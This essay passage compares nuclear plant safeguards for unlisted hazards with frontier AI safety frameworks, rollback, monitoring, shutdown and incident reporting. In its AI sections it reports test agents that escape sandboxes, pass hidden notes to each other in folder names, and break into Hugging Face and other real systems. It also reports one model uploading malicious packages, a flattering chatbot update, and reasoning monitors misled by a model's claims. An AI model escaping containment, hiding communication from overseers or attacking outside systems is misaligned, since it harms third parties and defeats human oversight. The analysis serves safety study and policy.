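Analysts using older methods of estimating human error treated this kind of improvised outdoor work as infeasible and gave it no credit in risk assessments. But by the end of 2020, according to Cooper and Franklin, the NRC had added FLEX to all its plant risk models, and many owners had added it to theirs. When NRC staff re-evaluated the risk at one reference plant, they found that FLEX and improved pump seals both reduced it.

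The amount of credit depends heavily on judgement. In his analysis of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, Hunter used a 1 percent chance that operators would fail to declare a long power loss. The lowest estimates from the 2019 project were about 0.1 percent, and the panel's figure for a flood was 19 percent. Hunter also assumed that portable equipment would fail three times as often as installed equipment, because the NRC had no agreed failure rates for portable equipment.

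Risk calculations should give portable equipment some credit, since a portable pump plainly reduces the risk. Some owners have asked the NRC for licence changes that rely on FLEX equipment, for instance as an extra source of power if the grid fails. The credit becomes dangerous if an owner uses it to justify weaker permanent protection, because the plant can then have the same calculated risk as before but less in reserve for an event that isn't in the calculation.

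### Drills and inspections

In the spring of 2011, the NRC carried out the first large check of portable equipment, inspecting the pumps and procedures that plant owners had adopted after the attacks of September 2001. Inspectors found problems at 12 of 65 sites, and some pumps did not work when tested. The results worried the NRC, although it concluded that the plants were still safe. Owners had clearly neglected some of the equipment within a decade of buying it.

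FLEX has stricter rules, but the NRC's experts doubted that owners' demonstrations of urgent tasks would stay representative. A freshly trained "A team" carried out the demonstrations, while the crew on shift during an emergency might have trained two or three years earlier. One expert recalled watching a test of a portable pump: "It took the personnel hours to get it up and running." The right mechanics eventually solved the problem, but a small night shift might not include them.

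The panel suggested that crews use the equipment in less extreme situations, to give them practice and reveal faults. This is a good idea, provided that equipment in use elsewhere is still available when the plant needs it.

In 2014 the industry also ran trial deliveries from its national response centres to the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. NRC staff afterwards accepted the industry's plan for supplying any US plant within 24 hours. The trials tested the contracts, loading and routes, but could not test a delivery through a region where the same disaster had damaged the roads, airports and telephones, which is when a plant would be most likely to need one.

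### Fukushima Daini: nine kilometres of cable

Fukushima Daini, also owned by TEPCO, stands about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. All four of its reactors were running when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami was lower there than at Daiichi, but it flooded the buildings by the shore that held the seawater cooling pumps. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their ultimate heat sink, while Unit 3 kept one working set of pumps.

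The staff first used steam-driven pumps to keep water in the reactors. They then lowered the reactor pressure and switched to electric pumps that normally top up the plant's water systems. This kept the fuel covered, but the heat could only go into large pools of water inside the containments. By the morning of 12 March, the pools at Units 1, 2 and 4 had passed 100°C and the containment pressure was rising.

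To cool the pools, the staff had to restart the seawater system. They inspected the flooded buildings during the first night and worked out which motors they could save. Replacement motors arrived by military aircraft and by truck. About 200 people then laid some 9 kilometres of heavy power cable by hand from a waste-treatment building that still had electricity, Unit 3's surviving pump building and mobile generators. When the pressure at Unit 1 began to rise faster than at Unit 2, the site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, changed the order of the work.

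Unit 1's cooling restarted at 01:24 on 14 March, about 58 hours after the tsunami, and Unit 4's followed that afternoon. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by the morning of 15 March, with their water below boiling point and their fuel undamaged.

Daini's staff were clearly skilled, but they had time to make repairs because one of the four lines connecting the plant to the grid stayed in service. It powered the control rooms, the instruments and the electric pumps that kept the fuel covered. Only three of the plant's 12 emergency diesels could still run, none of them at Unit 1 or Unit 2, so without the line both of those reactors would have been in station blackout. At Daiichi's Unit 1, fuel damage began four to five hours after the tsunami. On that timeline, Daini's 58-hour repair would have been more than two days late.

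Daini is still the best evidence that flexible equipment can deal with damage nobody planned for. The crews chose their cables and motors after seeing what the water had broken, and nobody could have designed a fixed backup for that exact pattern of damage. But the work took 200 people and supplies that were flown in, whereas FLEX plans rely on a much smaller crew for the first several hours.

### Duane Arnold: the equipment that stayed in its building

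The Duane Arnold plant's single boiling-water reactor had the same type of containment as the oldest units at Fukushima Daiichi. On 10 August 2020 it was running at 82 percent power when a derecho, a fast-moving line of severe thunderstorms, crossed Iowa. The staff had some notice, as forecasters issued a storm watch at 11:38 and a warning at 12:02, according to NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power Due to Derecho* (2021).

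A disturbance on the grid started both emergency diesels at 12:35. At 12:49 the plant lost all grid power and the reactor shut down. Winds stayed above roughly 130 kilometres an hour for more than 20 minutes, and the US weather service later estimated peaks of around 210. The storm damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The diesels immediately supplied power, and a steam-driven pump kept the reactor supplied with water.

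The storm also caused debris in the river to collect on the strainers that protect the diesels' cooling water. At 22:40 that evening one strainer clogged, cutting the flow to its diesel by more than a quarter, and operators opened a bypass around it. The other strainer got most of the way to its limit. The debris could have disabled both diesels in a common-cause failure, and Duane Arnold had no other emergency diesels and no neighbouring reactor to supply power. Grid power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours.

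The staff never moved the portable equipment. Hunter notes that they discussed bringing it out once the storm had passed and decided not to. The wind had slightly damaged the FLEX building. The diesel-driven fire pump, another possible source of water, was out of service for maintenance. In one of Cooper and Franklin's scenarios, a plant with a diesel under repair had connected three portable generators in advance, so an operator could restore power about 40 minutes after a blackout began.

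The NRC treats an event like this as a precursor, a possible first step towards an accident. Its analysts take the failures that actually happened as given and calculate the chance that further failures would have damaged the core. For Duane Arnold, Hunter's best estimate was 8 in 10,000, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 20. He then changed his assumptions about FLEX one at a time:

| Assumption | Chance of core damage, per 10,000 |
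|---|---|
| Best estimate | 8 |
| Portable equipment fails 10 times as often as installed equipment | 12 |
| FLEX can't help if the main steam-driven pump has failed and only its larger backup is running | 17 |
| Crews make mistakes with FLEX five times as often | 19 |
| No FLEX at all | 78 |

FLEX cut the calculated risk roughly tenfold, and still cut it fourfold in the worst of the cases that changed one assumption. That is a strong result, but it depends more on the crew than on the equipment. A fivefold increase in the chance of failing to declare a long power loss would bring that chance to 5 percent, well below the expert panel's estimate of 19 percent. Hunter didn't report a case in which the equipment and the crew both did worse than expected.

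FLEX also did not help with the most likely route to core damage, which made up about 35 percent of the remaining risk. In that sequence, both diesels and both steam-driven pumps fail, and the crew has about half an hour to restore power, which is too little time to tow a generator into place and connect it.

In later computer simulations by the NRC, pumping in water with the portable equipment prevented core damage in every loss-of-grid scenario that credited FLEX. The simulations assumed that the pump was already connected and running, so they tested whether it would supply enough water but not whether it could be put into operation.

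NRC inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance, but NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* lists a formal staff disagreement over the agency's initial evaluation of the event. The reactor did not run again that year. Its owner had planned to retire it in October, and Power Magazine reported that damage to the cooling towers led to an earlier retirement.

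Duane Arnold was a real emergency at a plant near full power, but the installed diesels worked. The event prompted engineers to calculate the benefit of FLEX, but they could not observe it directly.

### Zaporizhzhia: a month on diesels

On 4 March 2022, Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, which has six reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in Europe. The stress tests had not covered acts of war, so nobody had designed the plant's coping measures for this threat.

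Before the war, ten power lines connected the plant to the grid. Fighting cut them repeatedly, and on 23 September 2025 the plant lost all outside power for the tenth time. The backup line had been down since May, and that day the last main line failed too. Repairs had to wait for local ceasefires that the IAEA negotiated, and the line came back on 23 October.

For that month the plant relied on its emergency diesels. It had 20, and normally ran seven or eight at a time while the others were on standby or under maintenance. Seven diesels running for 30 days would log about 5,000 hours, more than five times the running time in Degonish's records for all US portable generators. Such a long test of emergency power was rare, and the plant passed it.

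The outage mostly tested installed equipment. Ukraine had bought mobile generators and pumps as part of its improvements after the stress tests, which gave the plant another reserve, but the IAEA's regular updates during the outage describe the permanent diesels supplying the power. Fuel deliveries were just as important, because no plant stores enough diesel to run its generators indefinitely.

The plant lost its main source of cooling water when the Kakhovka dam was destroyed on 6 June 2023 and the reservoir beside the plant drained away. A separate cooling pond kept its water, which gave the staff time to drill 11 wells. These supplied about 250 cubic metres an hour, enough for the ponds that cool the plant's safety systems. Much like the cables at Daini, the wells were improvised after the event to suit the site, in this case to replace a heat sink.

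Both successes depended on how little heat the reactors were producing. None had generated electricity since September 2022, and all six had been in cold shutdown since April 2024. By a standard approximation, decay heat three years after shutdown is about 0.02 percent of full power. For one of these reactors, that is roughly 0.6 megawatts, enough to boil away about a tonne of water an hour. One day after shutdown, the decay heat would have boiled away more than 20 times as much. The wells could not have supplied enough water for six reactors at full power. If the diesels had failed in October 2025, the staff would have had far longer to find another source of power than staff at a plant that had just shut down.

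In January 2026 the IAEA arranged another local ceasefire so that technicians could repair the backup line, which fighting had damaged again. The plant's safety still depended on one or two power lines, its diesel generators and both armies' willingness to let repair crews work. Restarting a reactor under those conditions would leave operators much less time to restore power in the next outage.

Zaporizhzhia also shows the risk of plans that assume outside help. Generators stored off site are useful only if trucks can reach the plant and whoever controls it lets them in. Permanently connected diesels, with plenty of spares, suited a siege better than equipment that had to be brought in.

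### Why the record is hard to generalise from

Daini, Duane Arnold and Zaporizhzhia all avoided fuel damage, but these three successes are weak evidence that any one safeguard is reliable. Daini relied on improvised cables, Duane Arnold on installed diesels that worked as designed, and Zaporizhzhia on installed diesels at reactors that had been shut down for years. Even if all three had tested the same safeguard, one that works only 37 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding all three times.

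People also study Daini because it survived. The crews at Daiichi improvised too, with car batteries and fire engines, but three reactors melted down. A fairer comparison includes all six running reactors that lost all their seawater cooling on 11 March 2011. In this comparison, improvised repairs kept the three Daini reactors undamaged while they still had grid power and instruments, but came too late for the three at Daiichi, which had lost AC power and instruments.

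No US plant is known to have lost all AC power while running at full power and then used FLEX to keep its fuel cool, so the programme's central claim remains untested. Owners could still learn a good deal more without an accident. Running each of the 180 generators in Degonish's records for 24 hours would add about 4,300 hours of experience, more than four times the total in his records. Inspectors could also call an unannounced drill at night and declare the main connection point unusable, so that the crew on shift had to find the other one in the dark.

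## Listed AI risks, and AI safeguards that do not depend on the list

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, also plan for a list of risks. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the severe risks they test for and the safeguards each risk triggers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

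### Capability thresholds as a design basis

A developer starts with a harm, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon, and works out what a model would need to be able to do to contribute. That ability becomes a capability threshold. The developer tests new models against it and has to add safeguards if a model reaches it. These usually include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

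The three leading US developers have chosen overlapping lists:

| Framework | Risks with thresholds | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "Research categories" for possible dangers that lack settled tests |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | A continuing search for further areas of severe risk |
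| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Regular reports that explain how the company chose its risks |

A misaligned system is one that acts in ways its developer did not intend.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release, so the framework worked as intended for a risk on its list.

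A capability gets onto OpenAI's main list only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarises as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. The measurability requirement is reasonable, since nobody can enforce a threshold they can't test for, but it keeps the least understood dangers out of the part of the framework that triggers safeguards. OpenAI studies some of these dangers, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests, in its research categories, but a danger nobody has thought of is in neither group.

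Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. The report must give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can at least examine and dispute the choice. Anthropic states that the policy isn't meant to be comprehensive and that the company deals with other risks elsewhere. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

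Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the closest parallel with nuclear regulation. The company sets its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. If a model reaches none of these thresholds, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and release. An unlisted hazard therefore gets the same treatment as one that somebody has ruled out, as it would under the NRC's 2026 proposal. Google DeepMind does apply other safety practices to all its models, and it has added risks to the framework before. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

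Under a nuclear design basis, designers must show that the plant's protections would hold, whereas AI developers mostly test whether the model could cause the listed harm. If it couldn't, they don't have to show that any protection would hold. The safety of a model below the thresholds therefore depends on the tests being right. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that such testing had become harder, partly because models can more often tell a test from real use.

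Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965. In established industries, engineers start building the argument when design begins and revise it until the system is retired. In the AI versions, the argument is mostly that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. Nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour to design decisions the way an engineer can trace an aircraft's, which makes the comparison a little unfair but also makes it riskier to depend on a final test.

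The timing of the safeguards leaves another gap. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company, not while it develops or uses the model internally. That makes sense for misuse by customers, who can't reach an unreleased model, but it is less help if the model does damage during testing.

### How the EU code looks for further risks

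The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the company frameworks in asking developers to look beyond listed risks. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must then search for other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what they know about their own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. They must also assess any of these that they decide could cause large-scale harm. Their testing must include open-ended work to reveal unexpected behaviour.

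METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on this chapter (METR, 2025). The template has a separate section on risk identification, but METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Nobody can prove that the required search is complete, which is also true of a search for initiating events at a nuclear plant. The duty to consider near misses is probably the search's most useful part, because AI developers copy each other's methods so closely that one company's accident is often a warning to the rest.

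### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, its chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and praised poor ideas. According to OpenAI's later account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Flattery was already on OpenAI's list, loosely speaking. Researchers had documented it in language models by 2023, under the name sycophancy, and OpenAI's rules for model behaviour included avoiding it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release covered sycophancy. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

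Before its release, the update did well in the standard tests, and a small user trial suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the test and trial results and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI therefore underestimated the problem, and its staff noticed a sign of it but set it aside. The problem would not have triggered the Preparedness Framework, which is reserved for much more severe harm. OpenAI limited the damage by going back to the previous version of the model. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, began withdrawing the update on Monday, and took about a day to finish. Its engineers could withdraw the update without first knowing which training signal was to blame.

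### OpenAI's agents and the improvised message board

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were running as agents, meaning they could use tools and act over many steps without a person directing them. Their task was to exploit known types of software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

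The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The sandbox had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agent left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended.

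OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this before the break-in:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The signs did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using Artifactory to communicate and to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
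| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator access | They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

On 8 July the agents got out again. They rebuilt the message board by hiding notes in folder names, and one exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that other people had exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

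Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded agents during training for finding ways around a broken task.

OpenAI had listed cyberattacks as a severe risk, and it used a sandbox because it knew a model might try to reach the internet. But it underestimated how capable its models had become at getting out. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company then had warnings and did not fully act on them. The message board is the best candidate for an unidentified hazard. Separate tests were supposed to be independent, and OpenAI's report gives no sign that anyone had planned for agents in one test leaving tools and passwords for agents in another. However, this hazard was unidentified only until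 late May. By early July, staff had seen the message board at least twice, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not grasp its significance.

Hugging Face did more than OpenAI to limit the harm at first. It detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, in a statement that Bailey (2026) quotes in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*. When OpenAI contacted it about stolen login details on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models only after a separate alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems.

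The damage was limited partly by luck. The agents were trying to get test answers, so they had no reason to destroy data or disrupt the service. Agents with the same access but a different task could have done much more damage.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

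Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, so the models could get online without breaking out. In one incident, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

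Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly said they believed the targets were simulated. In a longer investigation, researchers edited the record of the PyPI incident to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task.

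Anthropic had seen and published milder versions of both problems, so it classes these as known failures that were more severe than before. In the terms used for nuclear hazards, they were underestimated. An open internet connection is also a familiar kind of mistake that somebody could have found by checking. The gap in the list was narrower than these problems, in that Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

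Anthropic changed its explanation of the cause within a few months, but the most obvious remedy stayed the same. A properly closed connection would have prevented all four incidents whether the models were confused, biased or reckless.

PyPI's automatic security checks removed the malicious package, and the tests ran on computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. One model stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real, but this safeguard was unreliable, because the model usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

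### Protections organised by what they preserve

Safeguards that don't depend on identifying a specific cause are an old idea in AI policy. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) borrowed defence in depth from nuclear power and computer security. They recommended organising safeguards by function, partly because this gives some protection against unknown threats. They acknowledged that this approach makes it hard to decide which activities matter most or to tell how many threats those activities cover.

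| Safeguard | What it preserves | Who has adopted or required it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A chance to find problems while few people are exposed | Common among developers; the EU code gives it as an example |
| Logging and monitoring | Knowledge of what a model is doing or has done | OpenAI and Anthropic internally; the EU code requires monitoring after release |
| Limits on access and permissions | A boundary around what a model can reach | OpenAI and Anthropic in testing, with stricter limits since July 2026 |
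| Secured weights | The developer's control over copies of the model | All three frameworks above; the EU AI Act requires adequate security |
| Rollback | A working earlier version | OpenAI in 2025; the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| Shutdown | The ability to stop harm that is under way | OpenAI, for research and testing |
| Incident reporting | Other people's chance to respond and learn | California and the EU now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
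| Emergency plans | An organised response when ordinary procedures fail | California requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical incidents |
| Delay | Time to fix weaknesses before models become more capable | OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily |

### Noticing: staged release, logs and monitors

A developer that releases a model to a few people first can find a problem before it reaches everyone, but is less likely to find a rare one. If a problem appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of showing it. The developer would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance.

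The GPT-4o trial missed the new version's flattery, even though it was common, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and they did. Afterward, OpenAI planned to let some users opt in to test future versions and give direct feedback. Staged release would not have helped Hugging Face, because the models that broke in had not been released as part of that test, and one was never meant to be.

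Logs depend less on what a developer expects, because staff can search them later for a problem they hadn't imagined. Anthropic found all four of its incidents this way. But it didn't find the January incident until August, and the first search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look. At one minute each, reviewing those would take a person about 75 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used Claude to do it. In its scaling policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI analyse the logs, which it calls "eyes on everything".

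Monitoring is meant to catch a problem as it happens. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By November the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

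Both companies have tried their new monitors on the old incidents. OpenAI concluded that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's results were more mixed:

| Anthropic's safeguard | Result on the three incidents it studied in depth |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
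| Filters against cyberattacks, as used with a released model | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the PyPI incident and caught the others |

The reasoning monitor missed the PyPI incident because it concluded from the model's claim to be in a simulation that nobody was being harmed. This is a weakness for catching unknown failures, because a monitor that judges a model's explanation can repeat the model's mistake. A monitor that only checks whether data is leaving the sandbox would not depend on the explanation.

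These replays are useful, but they are an easier test than a new incident would be, because the companies knew what had happened when they chose and tuned the monitors. Most monitors also look for listed types of misconduct, such as deception or data theft. Outside checks have only just begun. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other groups would examine its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate its four incidents.

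### Containing: permissions and weights

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that developers can reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system now by limiting where they use it, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do. They don't need to predict whether or why the system would misbehave. For example, if a model can't send money, it can't make a harmful payment, whether because of a software fault, a criminal's trick or an aim of its own.

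The 2026 incidents are evidence for using such limits and against relying on any one of them. OpenAI's sandbox failed because every agent could reach the same package service, and Anthropic's failed because somebody had left the connection open. Some inner barriers held. For example, one agent at Hugging Face got temporary login details for a server but was refused when it tried to read the wider system's secrets. OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network control around its riskiest tests and removed shared services that agents could attack. Whether such layers could all fail together is a separate question.

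A developer can withdraw or switch off a model only while it controls all the copies. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Meta could not get them back. A company that publishes weights on purpose cannot recall them either. Several of the other safeguards therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

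Google DeepMind and Anthropic tie stronger security to their capability thresholds. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security that could resist very well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the models responsible into restricted storage and removed the original copies. A company that hasn't discovered a theft may have good security or poor detection, so it is hard to know how well any of these measures work.

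### Stopping: rollback and shutdown

The GPT-4o withdrawal is the clearest success for an AI safeguard that works regardless of cause. OpenAI had kept a good earlier version available, and most of the harm stopped once OpenAI withdrew the flattering one. A worse case may lack both advantages. Restoring an older model would not have removed the malicious package from the 15 systems that installed it or made stolen passwords secret again. At OpenAI, responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild an entire computer cluster.

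Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission could use this power to force a rollback that the developer refuses to make, but only for models the developer can still control.

OpenAI was slow to shut down a model family in July. Staff stopped the hacking test soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, reported shutting down the whole family by 23 July, and found one more copy running on 29 July. The company has since built faster tools, including Control Room, which was listed on its *Safety* news page in November. OpenAI can now halt research work within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

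The order may take much longer than the shutdown. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up something worrying. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute:

| Delay | Time | Actions at the average rate |
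|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the order | 35 seconds | about 3 |
| Alert and decision, at the limits | 1 hour | about 290 |
| From the start of the break-in's last day, 13 July, to the alert on 19 July | 6 days | the attack was already over |

Nuclear plants have the same problem when a shift manager has to declare a long blackout. A rule that staff must stop unless they can show the alarm is false deals with it better than a general power to stop, which responders had during the test on 27 June and decided not to use. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when on-call staff don't answer.

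Company frameworks are weaker on stopping development as a whole. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development. Most of these conditions depend on a model reaching a listed threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy now makes clear that the company may pause for any reason (Anthropic, 2026), but this is much weaker than a duty to pause.

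### Reporting incidents and planning for emergencies

Incident reporting has the best record of any of these safeguards in 2026. Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI the rest of the evidence it needed to identify its own models. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July, and Anthropic found three incidents the next day. Without such reporting, organisations that had been hacked might still not know.

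All of those announcements were voluntary. The legal duties are narrower than they look:

| Rules | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a listed catastrophic risk, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the law probably did not require a report. The EU code is broader because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model. A law meant to reveal unknown failures would also require reports of near misses, since the warning signs in May and June were more useful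 than a report after the break-in would have been.

Emergency plans have the least evidence behind them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research institute RAND Europe in 2025, recommended that governments and developers agree in advance how to detect such an incident, pass on the warning and contain the damage. Ordinary emergency services have no obvious role when a model is running on a company's servers, so it matters who can order those servers shut down and whether that person can be reached at night. OpenAI now pages staff around the clock for the most serious alerts and describes its incident procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

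The US cybersecurity agency CISA held a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in 2024. Such an exercise can reveal that two organisations don't have each other's telephone numbers, but not whether they would shut down a profitable service on weak evidence. The decision of 27 June suggests that shutting down the service is the harder part.

### Buying time

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training after its own breaches, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

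On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

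A company can delay training without knowing what might go wrong, which makes delay one of the most general safeguards. It is also expensive, and a company acting alone may only lose ground to its competitors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That achieves little if the aim is postponement, but the estimate doesn't measure whether Anthropic's security will be better in January.

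OpenAI's message board existed for about 14 days before an internal team noticed it. The company took another 40 days to take Artifactory offline, so a 14-day waiting period would have helped only if someone had been required to act on what the team had seen.

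## Whether the nuclear approach carries over to unknown AI failures

A developer that cuts off a runaway agent without knowing why it misbehaved is doing roughly what a plant's crew does with a portable pump. The argument that the nuclear approach carries over to AI has five premises:

1. Many causes of AI failure threaten the same few functions, and developers can identify those functions in advance.
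2. Safeguards for those functions survive the failure they are meant for.
3. People or automatic systems have time to notice the failure and act.
4. A safe state exists, and the safeguards can reach it.
5. Developers can test the safeguards without waiting for a real event.

If all five hold, a developer can limit the harm from failures nobody has listed. They may hold for some kinds of failure but not others, so the argument could work for a faulty chatbot update and still fail for a stolen model.

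### The literature on nuclear analogies

Few of the many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology bear on this argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Much of this literature is about arms races, deterrence, treaties and international inspection. A newer group of works, which Hatz finds quite optimistic, looks at how governments regulate nuclear power and other dangerous industries. These works recommend a strong safety culture, outside audits and incident reporting. Several also want developers to fix categories of risk and acceptable limits in advance, an idea from the part of nuclear regulation that depends on a list of identified hazards.

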